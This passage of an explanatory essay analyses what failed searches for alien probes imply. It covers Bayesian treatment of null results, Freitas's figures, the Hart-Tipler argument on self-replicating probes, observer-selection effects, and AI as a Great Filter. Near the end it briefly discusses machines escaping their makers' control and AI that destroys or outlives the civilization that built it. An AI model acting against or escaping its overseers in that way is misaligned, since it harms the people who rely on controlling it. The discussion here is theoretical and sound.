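| Hiding probe | 0.17 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Indifferent probe | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

Finding nothing lowers the probability of any probe only from 0.50 to 0.41, but it lowers the probability of a contact-seeking probe, the kind Bracewell proposed, from 0.17 to 0.02.

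The result depends most on the 0.9, which is debatable. Freitas's assumption would make it 1, but a contact-seeking probe that broke down long ago is no easier to find than an indifferent one. If we lower the figure to 0.5 to allow for breakdowns, the probability of a contact-seeking probe becomes 0.09 and the probability of any probe becomes 0.45.

Freitas (1983), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, gave several reasons why visitors might stay silent. They might want us to find them first, as an entrance examination, or they might get on with their work and ignore us. He concluded that the lack of messages is weak evidence against aliens in the Solar System, because whether visitors send any depends on choices we know nothing about. This reasoning is fair for visitors in general, but it doesn't apply to Bracewell's probe, because its makers have already chosen to talk.

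### Many probes

So far the calculation has assumed a single probe. If there are n probes, spread evenly and independently over the possible hiding places, the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

Freitas used the same expression for repeated searches for one probe. If each observation has a small chance p of finding it, the chance that n observations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a 99 percent chance of success takes about 4.6 ÷ p observations. He estimated that the wide-field telescope at Palomar could find objects 3 to 5 metres in radius near the Moon and around L4 and L5 if it spent a few percent of its time on each region for two years. The limit would be about 40 metres in orbits closer to the Earth, where objects move faster across the sky.

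Even a search with very poor coverage would probably find a probe if there were enough of them. With an f of 0.00001, the probability that all the probes would go undetected is 0.90 for ten thousand probes, but 0.00005 for a million. A null result can therefore limit the number of probes even when it provides almost no evidence about whether there are any. At this coverage, it would count heavily against more than about 300,000 evenly spread probes, which would have less than a 5 percent chance of all going undetected.

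Even this limit depends on a generous estimate of coverage. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, Freitas thought a more realistic figure was between 0.00001 and 0.00000000001. With the lowest coverage in that range, searches would almost certainly miss all of a million probes.

The assumed number of probes matters much more on a well-examined surface. If we have searched a third of the Earth properly, as Fields and colleagues assumed, a null result lowers the probability of a single probe from 0.50 to 0.40. If the choice is between no probes and ten, it lowers the probability of ten from 0.50 to 0.02. Fields and colleagues, who assumed ten probes for every body, found that we can be more confident that probes are absent from the Moon than from any other body they considered. But they counted photographed ground as searched, although nobody has looked at most of the pictures,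 and they assumed that a probe would be easy to tell from a rock.

This arithmetic assumes the probes are independent, meaning that missing one doesn't change the chance of missing another. Copies of a single probe are not independent. If one is too dark for our telescopes, they probably all are. If the original had instructions to hide, or to settle in the asteroid belt, its copies have them too. Repeated searches aren't independent either, because a second photograph with the same telescope won't show a probe that was too faint for the first.

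Suppose a million copies have a one in ten chance of sharing a design or policy that makes them all undetectable. The chance that they all escape detection is then at least 0.10, about 2,000 times the figure for independent probes, and adding another million copies would hardly change it. A null result could still rule out a million detectable probes, but undetectable probes don't become easier to rule out as their number grows.

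### Is the inference valid?

In 1985 Freitas rejected the Fermi argument, which he set out in steps: if aliens exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we have probably observed them; we have not observed them; therefore they are not here and do not exist.

Modus tollens is the rule that "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A". Freitas objected that the rule does not cover "if A then probably B", because something can be probable and still not happen. Putting "probably" in every line would repair the argument's form, but the third line would then be "it is not the case that we have probably observed them", and Freitas thought nobody could say whether that was true. He added that probability theory "cannot remedy the paradox", because we have no statistics on aliens and would have to make up the probabilities.

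Costa-Leite (2022), in *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses*, replied that the repaired argument is valid. As long as "probably here" and "probably observed" keep the same meaning throughout, we can replace each with a letter, and the argument becomes modus tollens used twice. The premises may still be false, but logic alone can't settle that. Costa-Leite also thought that Freitas was criticizing a proposed solution to the Fermi paradox, the conclusion that aliens do not exist, rather than the paradox itself.

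The reply works only if "probably" behaves like any other part of a sentence. *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens* (Yalcin 2012) gives a case where it does not. An urn holds 100 marbles. Of the 40 big ones, 30 are red and 10 blue. Of the 60 small ones, 10 are red and 50 blue. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it. If it is big, it is probably red. It is not probably red, since only 40 of the 100 are. But it doesn't follow that the marble is small.

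Stojnić disputes Yalcin's reading, objecting that the example neglects how words like "probably" depend on context, as Charlow mentions in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*. But if "probably" changes meaning between the two statements, Costa-Leite can't replace it with a single letter, and we still can't conclude that the marble is small. Either way, Freitas was right that the Fermi argument fails as a deduction.

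He was wrong about probability theory. If we lift the cup just enough to see that the marble is blue, we haven't proved that it is small, but the chance that it is big falls from 40 percent to 17 percent. Not observing aliens works the same way. If each "probably" in Freitas's chain means 60 percent, then aliens who exist have a 36 percent chance of being both here and observed. If we start with a 50 percent probability that they exist, not having observed them lowers it to 39 percent.

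The philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that we can't reject a theory just because it made what happened improbable. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal deck is one in 52, but drawing it is no reason to think the deck is abnormal. We need a rival theory that made the result more probable. For a null result, the rival is that there are no probes in the Solar System, which makes finding nothing certain. A null result favours this theory by 100 to 1 if the search had a coverage of 0.99, but by only 1.001 to 1 if the coverage was 0.001.

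Freitas's complaint about made-up probabilities is fair for the prior odds, which are a guess. It applies less to the coverage, which depends partly on telescopes we can test, although we still have to assume where aliens would put a probe. His stronger objection was that the evidence was very thin. He directed it at the statement that we have not observed aliens, which we know to be true. It applies better to the premise that we would probably have observed them if they were here. For an indifferent probe with a 0.001 chance of detection, that premise is false, and finding nothing barely lowers the probability that aliens exist from 0.50.

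### Perfect concealment

In 1973 John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that aliens know about us and deliberately keep out of sight. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu use the term more broadly and distinguish two versions. In the testable version, we have missed the probes because they are small and space is large, not because anyone is trying to hide. In the untestable version, aliens conceal themselves with technology so far beyond ours that no search could succeed. They might even surround us with a simulation of an empty universe.

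A perfectly hidden probe and an empty Solar System both make a null result certain, so no search can change how likely one is relative to the other. In the worked example above, the probability of a hiding probe rose from 0.17 to 0.20, but only because the probability of a contact-seeking probe fell. The probability of an empty Solar System rose in the same proportion and stayed three times as high. Even if a search were sure to find any contact-seeking or indifferent probe, finding nothing would raise the probability of a hiding probe only to 0.25.

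Finding nothing cannot make perfect concealment more likely relative to an empty Solar System, so the case for it rests entirely on how plausible it was to begin with. It also requires that the visitors can defeat every instrument we build, that they want to, and that every other civilization that comes here cooperates. If each of these had an independent chance of one half, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu cite calculations suggesting that no group of civilizations could enforce a policy of concealment across the whole Galaxy.

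Perfect concealment also explains too much, since it fits one probe or a million equally well. Although Freitas was hostile to the Fermi argument, he declined to use concealment against it because concealment gave only a "trivial explanation" for the apparent absence of aliens. If someone expected to find an indifferent probe and didn't, the failed search is no reason to think that the probe was hidden all along.

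An imperfectly hidden probe may still be detectable. One that looks like a boulder in a photograph may be warmer than the ground around it or made of a different material. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggested looking for such differences in the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's measurements of surface temperature and minerals. Because this search might detect some hidden probes, finding nothing would lower the probability that such probes exist.

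## Self-replicating and AI probes in the Fermi paradox

The argument from "none found" to "none exist" seems strongest for self-replicating probes, because a single launch could eventually put a machine around every star. The best-known arguments of this kind, by the astronomer Michael Hart about living colonists and by the physicist Frank Tipler about machines, did not rely on a search for artifacts.

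### Hart's argument and Tipler's

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the fact that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He calculated that a ship could travel at a tenth of the speed of light if it carried about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel. If settlers went to the 100 nearest stars and their colonies sent out ships in turn, they would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between trips. A lack of time could therefore explain the absence of aliens only if the first of them set out within the last 2 million years, which Hart thought an unlikely coincidence in a Galaxy about 10 billion years old.

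Hart argued that any explanation of aliens' absence based on their behavior, such as that they prefer contemplation to travel or destroy themselves, has to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. For example, the inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have had no interest in space in 600,000 BC but a great deal a thousand years later.

Hart mentioned robots in only one sentence, as *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) points out. Tipler (1981), in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a paper that appeared in English in 1980, made them central. His argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

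1. A civilization that can communicate between stars will have, within about a century, a machine of human-level intelligence that can copy itself.
2. If there have been other such civilizations, at least one launched a machine of this kind more than 300 million years ago.
3. The machine would copy itself from asteroids and other debris and send the copies to further stars, reaching the whole Galaxy within 300 million years.
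4. If the copies had reached the Solar System, we would have noticed.
5. We see no sign of them.
6. Therefore there have been no other such civilizations in the Galaxy.

Hart's argument has the same structure, with colonists instead of machines and a million years or so instead of 300 million.

The third premise is the strongest. Tipler assumed only a chemical rocket that reaches 90 kilometres a second by swinging past Jupiter and the Sun, and would take more than 10,000 years to get to the nearest star. At 5 percent of the speed of light, with 100 years to build each generation, the probes would need 4 million years to spread through the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes as slow as the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within 2 billion years.

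Drake disputed the first two premises in a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, printed under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. He objected that Tipler assumed "the possible to be the inevitable". Tipler had put the cost at about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo programme, because the builders would pay for only the first few probes. Drake thought that a probe carrying its own mining equipment would weigh at least hundreds of tons and cost more than Apollo, and that hardly anyone would pay for results 100,000 years away. That is plausible for most civilizations, but Tipler's argument requires only one exception. In the same issue, Jonathan Katz of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that no existing machine was any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus.

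To support the fifth premise, Tipler cited two books debunking UFO reports, but his main evidence was the asteroid belt. He argued that probes would probably have arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life, so they would have had no reason to hide, and the belt should now be full of their debris. He cited no survey of the belt, and he admitted that the evidence was not conclusive, because visitors with very advanced technology could stay undetected if they wanted to. The journal received his paper in November 1979, before Freitas and Valdes had published their first search. His case therefore depends on the Solar System looking untouched, and it is no stronger than the fourth premise.

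### How much would be missing

Freitas tested that premise in 1983 by estimating how much material the probes would use. He assumed that each probe weighs 10 billion kilograms with its fuel and makes ten copies. After 11 generations there would be 100 billion probes, about one for every star in the Galaxy.

| Built from Solar System material | Mass | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| One generation of ten probes | 10¹¹ kg | an asteroid 400 metres wide |
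| Every probe needed for the Galaxy | 10²¹ kg | Ceres, the largest asteroid |
| The same, for a million civilizations | 10²⁷ kg | half of Jupiter |

The first row matters most, because probes that copy themselves at each star need only enough material there for one generation. Ten probes would use up one small asteroid out of more than a million, or leave a crater a kilometre wide and 40 metres deep. Even a missing Ceres might not stand out, since astronomers think the asteroid belt has lost most of its original mass through natural causes. Freitas overstated the case when he doubted that we would notice the loss in the last row either. That loss is about 80 times the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so most of it would have to come from the giant planets, and taking that much would have disturbed the orbits of everything else.

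Freitas estimated that a probe factory would be no more than a kilometre across, too small for us to see except on the Moon and parts of Mars. It could build a generation of probes within 1,000 years, and those probes would then leave. The builders might instead put their factories in uninhabited systems and send only ordinary probes to the Solar System, and then there would be no mine here to find.

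Tipler's fourth premise therefore fails for a probe that makes ten copies and moves on, but it holds better if the probes stay and build. Tipler had both cases in mind, since he thought his probes could build space colonies and raise members of their makers' species in them. They could also make their presence obvious, for example with a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit around an inhabited planet.

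### Would anyone build them?

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that if the copies kept multiplying, a single probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. They argued that any species intelligent enough to build such a machine would see the danger and not build it. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did.

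By Freitas's figures, the probes would together weigh as much as Ceres after 11 generations. If the copying continued for 20 more, they would weigh 10⁴¹ kilograms, roughly the mass of all the stars in the Galaxy.

Hart's objection applies to the argument that civilizations would be too prudent to build self-replicating probes, since one reckless civilization would be enough. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations might build machines to hunt down such probes. But *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) cites a 2019 study which found that hunters generally would not reduce the number of probes by much.

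Tipler had considered the danger in 1980. His first safeguard was to integrate the controlling program so tightly with the rest that a copy without it could not work. His second was to have the probes found colonies of their makers' species, which could destroy any machine that went astray. He also thought that the makers might not mind losing control, because an intelligent machine would be a person with a right to freedom. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he called such machines our "mind children" and argued that we could equally fear losing control of our biological descendants.

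The safeguards are a fair reply to Sagan and Newman's claim that building such machines would be suicidal, but they also weaken Tipler's own case. A probe that reliably stops after ten copies is safe to launch but leaves us almost nothing to notice. A careful civilization would have reason not to build probes that never stop copying themselves, which are the ones we could not miss.

### Ellery's defence

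Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, is one of Tipler's main defenders. In *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), he says he was a "staunch Saganite" until he read Tipler. In an earlier abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, he calls Tipler's argument powerful and the replies to it weak.

Ellery adds what he calls a Copernican argument. We are not special, and we are developing self-replicating machines, so we should assume that any other technological civilization has developed them too. His group is working towards 3D-printing whole robots, including their electric motors, from material found in space. This is a better answer to Katz than Tipler had, but nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and our trying to build one doesn't show that others have succeeded.

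Ellery also responds to computer models in which colonization leaves large regions of the Galaxy empty, perhaps including the one around Earth. Those models assume settlers who move when their home fills up and whose colonies eventually die. He argues that a machine sent to explore would need only raw materials, which most stars should have, rather than a pleasant planet or a growing population. To prevent runaway replication, he proposes a counter that limits the number of generations, modelled on the limit to how often human cells can divide.

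Ellery disagrees with Tipler about the evidence. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* concludes that we would find it difficult to tell asteroid mining from natural processes. Self-replicating machines must make everything from what they find, so they would recycle heavily and leave little waste. In 2022 Ellery had suggested that large deposits of clay might reveal them. He expects probes to have used the Moon as a manufacturing base, and perhaps to have left us a buried gift in exchange for the materials. If he is right, we should see an asteroid belt without obvious debris whether or not probes have been there, so Tipler loses his main piece of evidence.

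### Why an intact Solar System proves less than it seems

A machine that consumed whole planetary systems would be obvious. Freitas wrote that it would convert the planets into more machines and strip the Sun for fuel, and he concluded that our existence rules out such machines nearby.

However, if machines had consumed the Solar System before we evolved, nobody would be here to notice. Every observer who evolves on a planet finds that planet intact, however many other planets the machines have destroyed.

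Two hypothetical galaxies each have 1,000 planets that would produce intelligent life if left alone. In the first, nobody builds machines that consume planets, and all 1,000 produce observers. In the second, such machines consume 999 of the planets before intelligent life evolves on them. The one surviving species in the second galaxy finds its own planet intact, as does every species in the first, so we can't tell which galaxy we are in from the fact that our planet is intact.

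Some philosophers would still favour the first galaxy because it contains 1,000 times as many observers. They rely on the self-indication assumption, under which a hypothesis gets more weight the more observers like us it implies. Under the self-sampling assumption, we are a random pick from the observers who actually exist, which gives no reason to favour either galaxy. Philosophers haven't settled which assumption is right.

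David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended the problem to the whole universe in June 2026. In his model a galaxy occasionally starts an "infection", a wave of machines or anything else that spreads at a steady speed, never stops, and leaves no observers like us behind it. If X is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by now, the fraction of galaxies still untouched is

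e^(−X).

If waves of self-replicating probes would reach half of all galaxies, ten times as many launches would reach 99.9 percent of them. Kipping assumed that waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, since humans took about that long to appear on Earth. At a tenth of the speed of light, the waves would have reached half of all galaxies by now if they had started in just one galaxy in a million. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. The expansion of the universe slows the waves, but Kipping found that it does not keep them from reaching most galaxies.

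Kipping told Universe Today that if a 99.9 percent full universe is inconsistent with what we observe, fewer than one in 10 quadrillion star systems can ever have started an infection. He called this the strongest statistical statement in SETI. But the limit depends on that premise, and Kipping explains in his paper that under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is compatible with an almost entirely full universe, because we would have evolved in one of the gaps.

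The self-indication assumption doesn't clearly favour an empty universe either. If the conditions that produce civilizations also produce infections, a universe with very few infections will have very few civilizations. Kipping's rough estimate, which he calls heuristic, is that the number of observers peaks when infections have filled about 63 percent of the universe.

The selection effect applies only to machines that would have prevented us from existing, so not finding a belt full of debris or a giant advertisement in orbit still counts as evidence against machines that would have left them. We can also look for machines around other stars. The light from stars they had enclosed would reach us long before machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light did, though machines moving at almost the speed of light would give much less warning. Ellery notes that astronomers have searched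 data from two infrared satellites for the waste heat of enclosed stars and found none, though warm dust can look much the same.

Tipler's argument is therefore strongest against machines that are easy to detect but leave living planets alone. We probably would not notice machines that were harder to detect, and we would not exist if more destructive ones had reached Earth.

### AI as an explanation of the silence

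Tipler's probes were AI with human-level intelligence, and he pointed out that they would keep exploring after their makers died out. More recently, AI has been suggested as a reason nobody has come. The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI may destroy or destabilize civilizations before they can live securely on more than one planet. A Great Filter is a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a civilization spreading through space. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) adds that accelerating technology shortens the period in which SETI could detect a civilization. That matters less in a search for artifacts, because a probe can remain in orbit long after its makers have changed or disappeared.

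An AI able to destroy its makers might survive them and spread, and we would then have to explain the absence of the AI instead of the absence of the aliens. Garrett's explanation therefore works only if the AI perishes too or never leaves home. That could happen if the AI were a weapon, or if it depended on power stations and factories that its makers had kept running, but it would have to happen almost every time. Ellery argues that a filter makes no difference if it comes after a civilization has built self-replicating probes, because the probes will already be on their way.

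Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilizations discover contraception and shrink until they die out. In this account, their machines never become conscious and remain tools, which stop working when nobody is left to use them. Dougan adds that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonizing the universe. But bacteria spread without consciousness, and so would a probe that followed its program. The conclusion also assumes that we would see the machines, an assumption that Freitas's figures undermine.

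An AI might also survive and choose not to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a 2026 article by Popov, who argues that much of the urge to conquer the Galaxy comes from prestige or romance, and that an AI helping to make decisions would persuade its civilization not to try. The paper accepts this argument for planting flags and heroic crewed voyages, but disagrees that every AI would stay at home, because cheap probes and archives would still be worth sending. It therefore expects civilizations that survive the dangers of AI to expand quietly.

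The null results count most against AI that expands visibly without destroying living planets, since we should have seen its constructions or heard from it. Our own existence is doubtful evidence against AI that consumes planets, and the absence of enclosed stars elsewhere is better evidence. If an AI stays at home or dies with its makers, we should expect to find nothing in the Solar System, and only a search of other stars could reveal it.

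The null results are very weak evidence against AI that explores quietly, because its probes could all share a design that we can't detect. Ellery suggests a test that would work even if the probe were gone. A probe that used the Moon as a base might have built nuclear reactors from lunar material, and these would have left unnatural ratios of thorium to neodymium and barium in the ground.
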